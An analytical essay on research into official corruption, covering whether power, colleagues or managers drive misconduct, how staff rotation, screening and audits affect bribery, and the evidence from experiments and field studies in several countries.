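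The state losing more often isn't good in itself, since the state is sometimes right. But the commission's judges also had shorter delays, decided more cases on their facts instead of on technicalities, and scored better for following due process. They didn't seem to have come under another powerful group's influence instead of the government's, since they ruled for the government more often when its opponent was a large corporation.

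The commission did not test candidates' honesty. Its appointees were similar to the president's in age, religion, sex and experience, but were about 35 per cent less likely to have run for political office. They may have been more independent people, or they may have felt freer because they didn't owe the president their jobs. Mehmood's results can't fully separate these explanations. A judge who is independent of the president may also still take a bribe from a private litigant. A commission of judges could also favour its members' friends and former pupils, which a count of the cases the state won would not reveal.

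## How power and corrupt colleagues change people in office

Dishonest people may seek power, which is the assumption behind screening. But power may also make honest people worse, or they may learn corruption from their colleagues. A customs service where a third of the inspectors take bribes would look much the same from outside in all three cases.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know how people behaved before they had power, or why they ended up where they did. If dishonest people seek power, the corrupt inspectors should have cheated more than other people before they applied, as Indian students who wanted government jobs seemed to. If power changes people, applicants who win the job in a lottery should become less honest than those who lose. If colleagues change people, recruits randomly assigned to a corrupt port should behave worse than those assigned to a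 clean one. The explanations can all be true at once. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), a paper on financial advisers, lists individual traits, co-workers' influence and the firm as the main factors in misconduct.

### Giving people power by lottery

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide some money. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 points, which reduced the followers' total by 180. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who led whom.

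Leaders had more power if they had three followers instead of one, or four options instead of three. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later repeated the game with 149 leaders at another European university. The table gives the share of leaders who chose a selfish option, estimated with a statistical model for the first experiment and counted directly for the second.

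| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments. Having more followers did so only in the first, and there is reason to doubt that result. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60 points, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders with three followers may have felt they were doing less harm to each one.

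The evidence for the effect of extra options is stronger, but it doesn't show that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option paid three times as much as the other selfish one, and a student who wouldn't cheat a stranger for 50 points might always have been willing to do it for 150. Whether power changes officials or only tempts them matters to an employer. An official who takes money only because his post offers so much of it should stop when moved to a post with less temptation, but one whom power has changed will take his new habits with him.

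### What honesty predicted

The second Swiss experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose, and the researchers announced the results. About 81 per cent named the default, 16 per cent the generous option and 3 per cent the selfish one. All leaders began with one follower and these three options. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after ten, the same 72 also got the very selfish option.

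Most leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Of these, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same kept to this in all of the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader who gained power would choose selfishly five times out of five rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent with more followers and 39 per cent with the extra option. Most of the increase came with the extra option, when the reward for selfishness tripled. Temptation again explains this at least as well as a change of character does.

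Several weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Those who scored high made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that gaining power affected them less than others, and conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from the corrupting effect of power.

This is less discouraging for screening than it sounds. Someone who starts out less selfish and then worsens as much as everyone else will still usually end up less selfish. With only 72 leaders gaining power, the experiment could also have missed a moderate protective effect. But if the finding is right, an honesty test will predict how a recruit behaves in a junior post better than it predicts how much she will change when she is promoted. (Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but one result from 168 students is no basis for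 choosing officials.)

### Older claims, and power that strengthens commitments

Many well-known claims about power come from experiments in which the participants had little or none. Researchers asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone, or had them play a manager in an exercise, and then measured how they behaved. Giurge and colleagues list several findings based on these methods, including the claims that power makes people lie more for their own benefit and makes them more confident when judging other people's ethical lapses.

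Participants who have just written about being powerful may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. The Ten Commandments experiment also began by asking participants to recall something, and other teams could not replicate its result. The claims about power need similar large replications before anyone designs a course around them.

Power may also make some people behave better. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, studied moral identity, or how much people see being moral as part of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. A review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), offers one explanation, which is that power can change people but also frees them to act on what they already want.

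The finding by DeCelles and colleagues seems to conflict with the Swiss result, in which honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power. The two studies measured different traits and set up power differently. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of being powerful, whereas the Swiss leaders could take real money from people in the room, which is closer to the position of an official who handles fines or permits. Neither study used people who had held office for years, so strong commitments might help in some posts and fail in the most lucrative ones.

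### Advisers who acquire new colleagues

After regulators expelled the fraudulent brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms. Their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The newcomers may have influenced them, but a firm willing to hire people from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed others like them. Colleagues may also behave alike because they work under the same sales targets.

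Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, got around this by studying 483 mergers between American financial advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. Suppose two merging firms both have branches in Boston and Chicago, and the merged firm combines the branches in each city. The buyer's Boston advisers have a history of misconduct, but its Chicago advisers don't. The acquired firm's advisers all worked for one employer before the merger and all work for another after it. If those in Boston now get into more trouble than those in Chicago, their new colleagues are a likely cause.

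The researchers compared only branches within the same firm, so their method would still work if a merger happened for fraud-related reasons that affected the whole firm. For instance, a firm with a bad name might want a respectable buyer. The method would fail only if firms merged because of what was going on in particular branches, which seems unlikely to happen often.

Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past misconduct were 38 per cent more likely to commit misconduct over the next three years. The starting risk was low, so if 18 in 1,000 advisers would have offended anyway, a 38 per cent rise means about seven more. In 5,000 computer simulations that assigned advisers at random to branches of their firm, the effect was never as large as the real one.

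Lax managers don't seem to explain the result, because it was almost identical when the researchers left out supervisors. It also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. The effect was somewhat stronger among colleagues of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the evidence for that difference is weak. One would expect such a difference if advisers pick up bad habits from people they talk to.

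The published version of the study (*Journal of Finance*, 2018) reached the same conclusion. In an article for managers, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (2018), Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues. They add that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones. If that is right, a firm can't expect to reform a bad branch by sending it a few well-trained people.

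### Police partners and crews

In the Chicago simulation, removing bad police officers reduced use-of-force complaints by 6 per cent, but the simulation left out any effect on colleagues. If officers influenced each other as much as advisers do, each case prevented would prevent another 0.59 on average, and the fall would be about 9.5 per cent.

The evidence on police is mixed, however. Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, used more than a million emergency calls to work out which of 3,475 Dallas officers had worked together on each day of 2013 and 2014. Officers who answered calls with colleagues who had a disciplinary record were no more likely to commit misconduct. An officer's own past misconduct predicted misconduct better. Simpson and Kirk had data only on misconduct that the department had punished, so they could have missed colleagues' influence on misconduct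 that went unpunished. Two officers who answer a burglary call together also have much less time to influence each other than two advisers who share an office for three years.

Longer relationships may matter more. Getty and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the variation in misconduct allegations against new officers to the field training officers who had supervised their first months on the street. Some of that variation may reflect the districts where the new officers trained. Departments don't always choose these trainers with care. Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin had 22 complaints on his record and was training recruits when he murdered George Floyd in 2020, and two of the three officers who looked on were rookies.

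Some officers commit crimes together. In Chicago, Sergeant Ronald Watts and more than ten other officers spent nearly twenty years extorting money from drug dealers at a public housing complex and framing residents who refused to cooperate. In *Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department*, Jain, Sinclair and Papachristos (2022) searched for similar groups in complaints from 1971 to 2018. They linked officers named in the same complaints, looked for tight clusters, and scored each cluster on features such as how often its members were named together and how rarely they were named with officers outside the cluster.

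Researchers identified 160 possible crews with 1,156 members, or 3.4 per cent of all officers. Crew members were involved in 24 per cent of complaints about force, 27 per cent of the city's misconduct settlements and 23 per cent of incidents in which police shot someone.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a large share of complaints was almost guaranteed, because they chose the crews partly for the many complaints against their members. The shootings are better evidence because they played no part in the selection. But a shooting counts if even one crew member filed a report on it, and crew members filed only 12 per cent of the individual reports on these shootings. Crew members also took part in about 15 per cent of arrests, roughly the same as their share of all complaints. Busy officers in violent districts would produce some of this pattern without any conspiracy, although many of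 the people the Watts crew arrested were innocent.

The method found 15 of the 29 officers in three crews that investigators or journalists had already exposed, and missed one crew entirely. In a *Correction* (2023), the journal's editors added that the data left it unclear whether there was substantiated misconduct in the crews. Northwestern University's *Chicago police data study yields index for identifying networks of criminal cops* (2022) therefore overstates the finding in its headline. The index could help investigators decide where to look, but it can't establish whether officers corrupted each other or were already corrupt and sought each other out.

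### When the boss needs the bribes

Colleagues can also make an official corrupt without changing his views. Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), in *The Real State*, spent years building relationships inside the traffic police of Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of the Congo. The manager of each station sends teams of officers into the street and lets them collect bribes. In return, he demands vehicles rather than a cut of their cash. Each team must bring a quota to the station, where he takes bribes from the drivers himself.

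Bribes made up 78 per cent of the branch's revenue and fines the other 22 per cent, according to the study's summary. The quota produced 63 per cent of the bribes, or about half of the branch's revenue. An officer who brought in only drivers who had broken the law might well miss his quota, and the manager decides who gets to work the street.

The researchers arranged for managers to lower some teams' quotas on randomly chosen days. They found that the quotas made the police worse at managing traffic and no better at enforcing the traffic code. Because the days were chosen at random, differences in the officers' honesty can't explain the result.

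In *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme*, Sanchez de la Sierra recommends that reformers target managers instead of the officers under them. The Ghanaian researchers suspected that superiors had undermined their course, though their evidence, which came from promotions, was thin. Managers may also be harder to influence. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2013) proposes that power makes people follow their own preferences and ignore the ethical climate around them. If so, honest subordinates will do little to improve a corrupt boss.

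### What a course or an entry test can do

If most corrupt officials were already dishonest before they took office, entry tests would be the right tool, and employers would only have to worry about how accurate the tests are. A short ethics course would do little, because such courses seem to help dishonest people least.

To the extent that power itself makes people worse, screening and training recruits comes too early. An entry test measures people who have had little chance to steal, and an academy course prepares them for temptations they may not face for ten years. Training people just before they gain power may not be enough either. The Swiss leaders had stated what a responsible leader should do, and heard that nearly everyone agreed, just before they played. This was much like a brief ethics lesson, yet four in five of those who gained power went against it at least once. The experiment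 had no group without this lesson, so the lesson may still have helped. An employer should at least review people's conduct each time it promotes them, and not rely on a test they passed as recruits.

Contagion makes screening more valuable in an honest organisation. Dimmock and Gerken estimate that keeping out an adviser who would have committed two offences prevents about three in all. Screening is less valuable in a corrupt organisation, because colleagues will teach the honest recruits to break the rules. Ethics courses have the same problem when trainees return to work among corrupt colleagues. Teaching colleagues to intervene could help where most of them are honest, but a police force could probably do more by choosing its field training officers well than by adding a week to the academy course.

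Where managers run the corruption, courses and entry tests for junior staff are unlikely to achieve much. A Kinshasa officer who passed even a very good honesty test would still have a quota to fill. If a force can afford only one thorough background check, it should check the person about to take charge of a station.

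## Rotating officials between posts

Rotation is meant to give corrupt officials and the people who bribe them less chance to build trust in each other, so it doesn't require anyone to be honest.

Corrupt deals need trust because no court will enforce a bribe. Suppose an importer pays a customs officer to undervalue his cargo, and she keeps the money and charges the full duty. He can't sue her. Normally she would keep her side of the deal because she wants his next bribe too, and cheating him would end the arrangement.

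Let b be what each side gains from each corrupt exchange, and g the extra amount the officer gains, once, by taking the money and doing nothing for it. Let q be the chance that the same two people meet in any later period, and d the value today of a dollar one period later. If the importer never again pays an officer who has cheated him, cheating costs her q·b·d in the next period, q·b·d² in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to q·b·d/(1−d), so the deal holds if

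q·b·d/(1−d) ≥ g

Take b = 10, g = 30 and d = 0.9, and suppose the customs service draws an officer at random for each shipment.

| Officers in the pool | Chance of meeting the same one (q) | Value of future deals | Gain from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | 45 | 30 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/3 | 30 | 30 | Just |
| 4 | 1/4 | 22.5 | 30 | No |

Bribery survives rotation among three officers or fewer, but this limit depends heavily on d, the value of the next deal relative to the current one. An importer who ships every week values the next deal almost as much as the current one, and with d = 0.99 bribery survives in a pool of 33 officers. Rotation should therefore work best against people who seldom need the official and worst against regular customers, who have the most to gain from corrupting her.

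Moving an officer to another port every three years does much less than drawing a new one for each shipment. A weekly importer would meet her about 150 times before she left, and q would be close to 1 until the end. With d = 0.9, even four remaining deals are worth about 31, enough to keep her from cheating. (In strict theory a known departure date ruins the whole arrangement, because partners who expect to be cheated in the last deal have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Real people seldom reason that far.)

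A larger pool of officers may not help if importers tell each other who has cheated them. Suppose they all stop paying any officer who cheats one of them. That officer then loses bribes from every importer, worth 10 × 9 = 90, regardless of the pool's size.

Extortion doesn't depend on trust in the same way. An officer who refuses to release a legal cargo until the importer pays can take the money and release it on the spot, and her replacement can do the same the next day. So even where rotation works as intended, it should mainly reduce corrupt deals that benefit both sides.

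### Bribery between strangers in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption, although nobody had tested whether it worked. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested rotation on volunteers in Bonn, most of them students. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer a player acting as an official up to 9 talers, which participants later exchanged for cash. The experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The instructions didn't mention bribery.

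The firm paid a fee of 2 talers to offer a bribe. If the official accepted a bribe of 6 and made the corrupt decision, both players ended the round with 48, a gain of 12 each. An official who took the 6 talers but decided honestly ended with 54, which was 6 more than she got by making the corrupt decision. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

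Some pairs stayed together throughout. Under rotation, a computer formed new pairs every round, and nobody knew whom they were playing.

| | Same pair throughout | New pair each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Corrupt decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |
| Average earnings per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers | +9% |

Firms offered less under rotation, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. But some officials still made corrupt decisions, which they wouldn't have done if everyone had cared only about money. Some people evidently repay a favour even to a stranger they can't identify. Abbink's example is bribery over the choice of Olympic host cities, where the two sides don't expect to deal with each other again.

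The data on fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so Abbink didn't randomly assign people to the two conditions. The rotation sessions also produced only nine independent groups. Still, the fall in corrupt decisions is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01, one-sided test).

The result is harder to apply to a real customs post. An importer can recognise an official who has cheated it, ask other firms about her and follow her to her next job, but a firm in the laboratory could do none of these things. The experiment therefore removed almost every means of enforcing a bribe, while real rotation only weakens some of them. The students also had no boss who expected a share and no colleagues to lose, and they earned an average of about 36 German marks.

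In later experiments, rotation consistently changed how officials behaved, but its effect on the people offering bribes varied. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation reduced the share of bribes they accepted and the number of harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. The repeated-dealing condition doesn't easily explain the officials' response, because if an official can't cheat the firm, g is zero and the deal should hold at any value of q. Perhaps officials were less willing to take a risk for a firm that might never pay them again.

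*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that rotation made officials in both countries less likely to grant a favour in return for a bribe. German firms responded by bribing less often and offering less, but the effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. Bühren argues that guanxi, the Chinese practice of building strong ties of trust and mutual obligation, leads firms to expect a favour in return even from a stranger. This is possible, but a significant result in one country and an insignificant one in the other don't establish that the countries differ.

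If players were considering future deals, one would also expect the time between rotations to matter. It made no difference in a Czech experiment reported in *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool*.

### Customs posts

Many customs services use rotation. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they used it, according to U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*. The most common interval in the European Union is five years, which by the arithmetic above is far too long to deter an importer who ships every week from corrupt dealings.

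The most striking success comes from Moldova's customs service, which moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. After it rotated 80 per cent of the staff at its Cahul office, the office collected more revenue in one week than it had in the previous month. Revenue is a better measure than opinion because it is duty actually paid. But the service reported this result itself, and it covers only one office for one week. The new officers surely knew that headquarters was watching them, and the gain may have faded, as it did in Ghana, where traffic police filed more cases for only about three months after their course. Revenue figures from Cahul a year later would be much better evidence.

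In a survey of 107 customs workers in Kenya, 70 per cent agreed that rotation had increased revenue. This is weak evidence, because they were judging their own employer's policy by agreeing or disagreeing with a favourable statement.

In Serbia in the 1990s, rotation failed because corrupt networks quickly adapted to the new border crossings. Several rounds of rotation also failed in a customs division in Shenzhen, China, where staff had copied the bribery practices of other divisions. Both cases fit the version of the condition in which reputations are shared, so that an officer who arrives at a new crossing with a recommendation from the last one is already known there.

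The researchers who described the Serbian failure still considered rotation generally effective and advised using it where corruption is high. They may be right about randomly assigning cases within a port. Moving people between ports is riskier, because a corrupt officer may spread misconduct to new colleagues, as financial advisers with a record of it seemed to do after mergers.

Countries also differ in whom they rotate. Estonia and Lithuania required only high-ranking border officials to relocate, while Poland and Bulgaria exempted them. The Estonian and Lithuanian rule makes more sense if managers organise the bribery, as they did in Kinshasa's traffic police, because rotating only their subordinates would give them new people to collect bribes.

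A customs service could test rotation by introducing it at a randomly chosen half of its ports. It could then compare the values that importers declared with those recorded by the exporting countries, whose records local officers can't alter.

### A successor who can find what you hid

Rotation may also improve conduct without breaking up any relationship, because the next person in a post can discover what the last one concealed. The best field evidence for this comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a study of 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina and 1,248 of the firms they dealt with.

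Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated its risk every month. If she reported that the firm was in trouble, she also cast doubt on her own judgment in recommending the loan. The bank recommended giving each firm a new officer after three years. This didn't always happen, but 58 per cent of the relationships that lasted at least 34 months ended within the next three months.

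Officers rated healthy borrowers from 1 (safest) to 3. If the ratings were honest, firms rated 2 should have defaulted more often than firms rated 1. The researchers allowed for the ratings that other banks gave the same firms, and found that the gap changed as the relationship went on:

| Time in the relationship | How much likelier firms rated 2 were to default than firms rated 1 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 points |
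| End of the second year | No difference |
| End of the third year, with a successor due | 28 points |

Computer-generated ratings based on the firms' accounts and repayment history were no more or less accurate in the third year, so the firms had not become easier to judge. The officers' ratings improved even in relationships that continued past the third year, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to improve them.

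The officers' careers suggest why their reporting changed as rotation approached. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the reduction was two to four times as large. A successor who reported bad news in her own first six months lost nothing. Reporting didn't change among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

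This evidence is persuasive, although it comes from one bank and concerns concealment rather than bribery. It also shows a weakness of the three-year rule, because for much of the second year the ratings were almost useless for predicting which firms would default. Shorter terms might produce more honest reports, but an officer who is about to leave has little reason to get to know a borrower. Hertzberg and colleagues couldn't test other intervals or compare the bank with one that never rotated its staff.

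France, Germany, Italy and the United States apply similar reasoning to company audits, requiring the lead partner to hand over to another after a fixed period. In 2008 Hertzberg and colleagues knew of no earlier empirical evidence that rotation rules of any kind improved incentives. Their results suggest that a partner who expects a successor should be quicker to report a client's problems.

The comparison with loan officers is imperfect, however, because a bank wants to know which of its loans are bad, while an audit firm may be less keen to learn that it approved false accounts. An incoming partner who exposes her predecessor at the same firm could lose the client and invite a lawsuit against her own partners. Replacing the whole firm would avoid this conflict, but each time the new auditors would start without knowing the company.

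### Bank examiners

American bank supervision is an example of rotation in which the successor works for a different employer. By law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't arrange for the more lenient team to come in a bad year. Both teams rate the bank on the same scale.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. State supervisors didn't systematically reverse the federal downgrades when their turn came.

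State supervisors may be more lenient because banks pay examination fees to them but not to federal supervisors. The difference in downgrades was larger for bigger banks, which pay higher fees, and Agarwal and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence of capture. More banks failed in states with more lenient supervisors, although a weak local economy could both cause bank failures and make supervisors reluctant to add to banks' troubles.

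Because banks knew the schedule, some began tidying their accounts before the federal team arrived. A regulator that wanted to see a bank's normal condition would do better to keep secret the date, or at least the choice of team.

These results support having two independent agencies examine the same bank, but they don't show that an individual examiner becomes more lenient over time, which is the usual argument for rotating examiners. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, has been arguing with Congress's audit office about this issue.

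GAO interviewed 109 federal examiners for *Bank Supervision* (2024), after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. It found that the FDIC rotated the examiners who led its inspections but not the case managers, who review the reports on large banks and coordinate all communication with those banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moved staff in similar roles every five years. Examination staff from two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with bankers that may have been inappropriate.

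The FDIC rejected rotation for case managers. It argued that they are themselves a defence against capture, that they work in regional offices and visit banks only occasionally, and that other controls already cover the risk. GAO then narrowed its recommendation, asking the FDIC to consider a rotation rule only for the managers responsible for the largest and most complex banks, about 55 in all. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO urged the FDIC's chairman to act on it in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

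GAO's case is plausible but rests on a few anonymous interviews. The two bank failures don't strengthen it much. The FDIC supervised Signature Bank, but the Federal Reserve, which did have a rotation rule, supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Both regulators had identified many problems as early as 2018, and neither took enforcement action before the banks collapsed.

Examiners also told GAO that managers had changed or deleted their findings without consulting them. By June 2026 the FDIC had adopted procedures to prevent this at large banks. That reform may well matter more than rotation, because a case manager who can delete a finding without anyone noticing can protect a bank in her first month, before she is due to rotate.

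In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied how much individual examiners differ, using 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings and financial and market data, then measured how far the examiner departed from the prediction. Some examiners were persistently tougher than others. An examiner whose stringency was one grade higher tended to rate other banks about a quarter of a grade more harshly than predicted.

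This matters because banks responded to the ratings. A rating one grade tougher than predicted was followed by a 5.9 per cent fall in the bank's assets and a rise in its capital. A bank that kept the same lenient examiner for ten years could therefore take more risks throughout, even if the two never exchanged favours. Rotation would at least limit how long any bank benefited from a lenient examiner.

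Rotation might also waste local knowledge. Examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank gave ratings that were closer to those predicted from the bank's data, by 0.033 of a grade, or about 15 per cent of the average deviation. Beyhaghi and colleagues infer that nearby examiners learn things that the data don't contain. But an examiner who had come to like the bank's managers would also depart from the prediction. Banks that received unexpectedly lenient ratings later had more bad loans, which is hard to explain if the examiners were lenient because they knew something good about the banks.

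The effect of distance is small, and an agency could avoid most of the loss by rotating examiners between banks in the same city.

Rotation can't correct a mistake that the whole agency is making. Examiners in general were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. In those periods, a new examiner would probably have been about as lenient as the old one.

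### Selling posts, schedules and introductions

Rotation gives somebody the power to decide who goes where, and officials may pay for the best posts. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes, partly to recover what they had spent. An officer who pays $5,000 for a two-year posting has to collect about $48 a week to break even. Even an officer who paid nothing may not know whether her next post will be as profitable, so she has reason to take as much as she can before she leaves.

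Staff can sell the rotation schedule itself. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret schedule to criminal groups, who could then tell which officers would be working where. If the service had assigned officers by drawing names on the morning of each shift, the secretary would have had less information to sell.

When officials rotate, the intermediaries who introduce clients to them often stay in place. U4 describes a model by Bayar in which rotation can increase corruption by creating work for these intermediaries. No single importer finds it worthwhile to befriend each new officer, but a customs broker can befriend an officer once and sell the connection to many clients.

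Under the repeated-dealing condition, this effect could be large. With four officers in the pool and one shipment a month, an importer's future business is worth 22.5 to each officer, less than the 30 she could gain by cheating him. A broker who handles shipments for ten such importers meets each officer two or three times a month on average, so his business is worth about 225 to her, far more than she could gain by cheating. Bayar argues that very frequent rotation would discourage brokers too, because they would have to keep making new friends. Random assignment among a fixed group of officers wouldn't discourage them in this way, because they would soon know every officer.

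A superior can also transfer an officer as punishment, for instance for refusing to share bribes, and call it routine rotation. Most participants in a study of the Turkish national police thought their force often applied its rotation policy unfairly. One admitted getting a false medical report to avoid a transfer that he believed his superiors had planned for political reasons. Romania repealed mandatory rotation for sensitive posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism.

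Rotation costs money and can disrupt work, even when it is run honestly. The Namibian police rarely used their rotation policy because of the cost, although officers thought it reduced corruption. In El Salvador, customs staff arrived at new posts without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. Countries with few trained auditors lose more when they move one to an unfamiliar job. A study of civil servants in Rome found that rotation helped their professional development, so the loss of skill isn't inevitable, but a service would need to plan for training and handover.

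### Chinese judges who move down a court

Transfers can also create the relationships that rotation is supposed to break. In China, a judge in line for a leadership post often spends some time in a lower court first, usually as one of its leaders. If she moves from an intermediate court to a basic court beneath it, her former colleagues will hear the appeals against her new court's rulings. Her court looks better if they overturn fewer of its decisions, and they may want to help her because she is likely to be promoted and could later return the favour.

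Zhu (2024), in *The Fall of the Patron Saint of Justice*, used a database of 133 million Chinese verdicts to test whether this happens. He compared basic courts that received a judge from the court above with courts that did not, before and after the transfer. The share of the receiving court's civil rulings that appeal judges overturned or sent back was about 2 percentage points lower in the year of the move and in each of the next three years.

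The paper's abstract gives the fall as 8.4 points, which is almost exactly the sum of the first four yearly estimates. Adding them overstates the fall, because a rate that is 2 points lower in each of four years has fallen by 2 points, not 8.

Zhu considered whether reversals fell because the transferred judge had improved her new court. He found no sign that the court's first rulings got better, since litigants filed as many appeals as before and its judges did not write longer reasons for their decisions. Appeal judges wrote somewhat shorter reasons when they upheld the court's rulings, as they might if they found those rulings hard to defend. Reversals still fell when Zhu excluded cases that the transferred judge had decided herself.

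Reversals didn't fall after judges moved up to the appeal court, or after legal assistants moved down. Zhu takes this as further evidence of favours, because appeal judges have little to gain from helping either group's court. But a legal assistant would also have less to teach a lower court than an experienced appeal judge would.

The fall looks real, but it is less certain that it reflects favouritism. The length of a judge's reasons is a crude measure of quality, and the shortening was statistically significant in only one year. A judge who has spent years hearing appeals also knows which mistakes lead her old court to overturn rulings, and could teach her new colleagues to avoid them without writing longer rulings. Outside judges could help settle the question by reviewing a sample of the upheld rulings without knowing which courts they came from.

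Even before the answer is known, China could remove the temptation by sending judges to lower courts whose appeals go to a different intermediate court, as Zhu suggests. They would still gain the experience the policy is meant to give them, and judges they don't know would review their work.

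## Audits, penalties, pay and limits on discretion

An employer can also leave its staff where they are and change what misconduct costs or earns them. Take the traffic officer who accepts $20 to wave through an overloaded lorry. Let g be his gain from one bribe, p the detection probability, and F the penalty, meaning everything he loses if someone catches him. If he cares only about money, and dislikes a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 exactly as much as a certain loss of $10, he will refuse the bribe when

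g < p × F

Suppose the penalty is dismissal, and his job is worth $5,000 more to him than the next best one he could get.

| | Detection probability (p) | Penalty (F) | Expected cost of a bribe | Does a $20 bribe pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 | Yes |
| Higher pay doubles the penalty | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 | Yes |
| Detection becomes five times as likely | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 | No |

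The expected penalty for misconduct is the probability of being caught (p) multiplied by what the official loses if caught (F). Higher pay and harsher penalties therefore do not deter misconduct where nobody gets caught. Hiring more inspectors also does little to deter it if courts let everyone off.

The condition leaves out conscience, which monitoring might weaken. *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality* (Boly and Gillanders, 2018) describes an experiment by Schulze and Frank in which 9.4 per cent of players took no bribe without monitoring, compared with 0.9 per cent when they risked detection. Perhaps the risk made taking bribes feel acceptable. But the smallest bribe carried no risk, so players also knew from the rules which bribe was safe.

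### Roads in Indonesia and mayors in Brazil

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports a randomised trial on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. For some villages, the government raised the share of projects it audited from the usual 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Olken measured missing money as the gap between the official cost of each road and independent engineers' estimate of its real cost. The audits cut missing spending by 8 percentage points.

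That is a significant amount of money, but a modest effect for a 25-fold increase in audits. An audit leads to punishment only if the auditor spots the theft and reports it, and someone then imposes a penalty.

Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects did less. Olken found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Labourers know when they haven't been paid, but a thin layer of gravel harms each villager only slightly, so everyone can leave it to someone else to complain. Public monitoring may work better when the loss is easy to see. According to U4, Keefer and Roseth (2024) found that informal audits combined with monitoring by parents made suppliers in Colombia less likely to skimp on school meals.

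Brazil audits randomly chosen municipalities on how they spend federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The study covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The effect is smaller than the Indonesian one, which was a fall of 8 percentage points. If corruption consumed 25 per cent of a town's funds, a fall of 8 per cent would bring it to 23 per cent, while a fall of 8 percentage points would bring it to 17 per cent.

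Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, which would include prosecution. This explanation is plausible given the rise in legal action, but it comes from a model of how politicians behave, so it is less certain than the 8 per cent figure.

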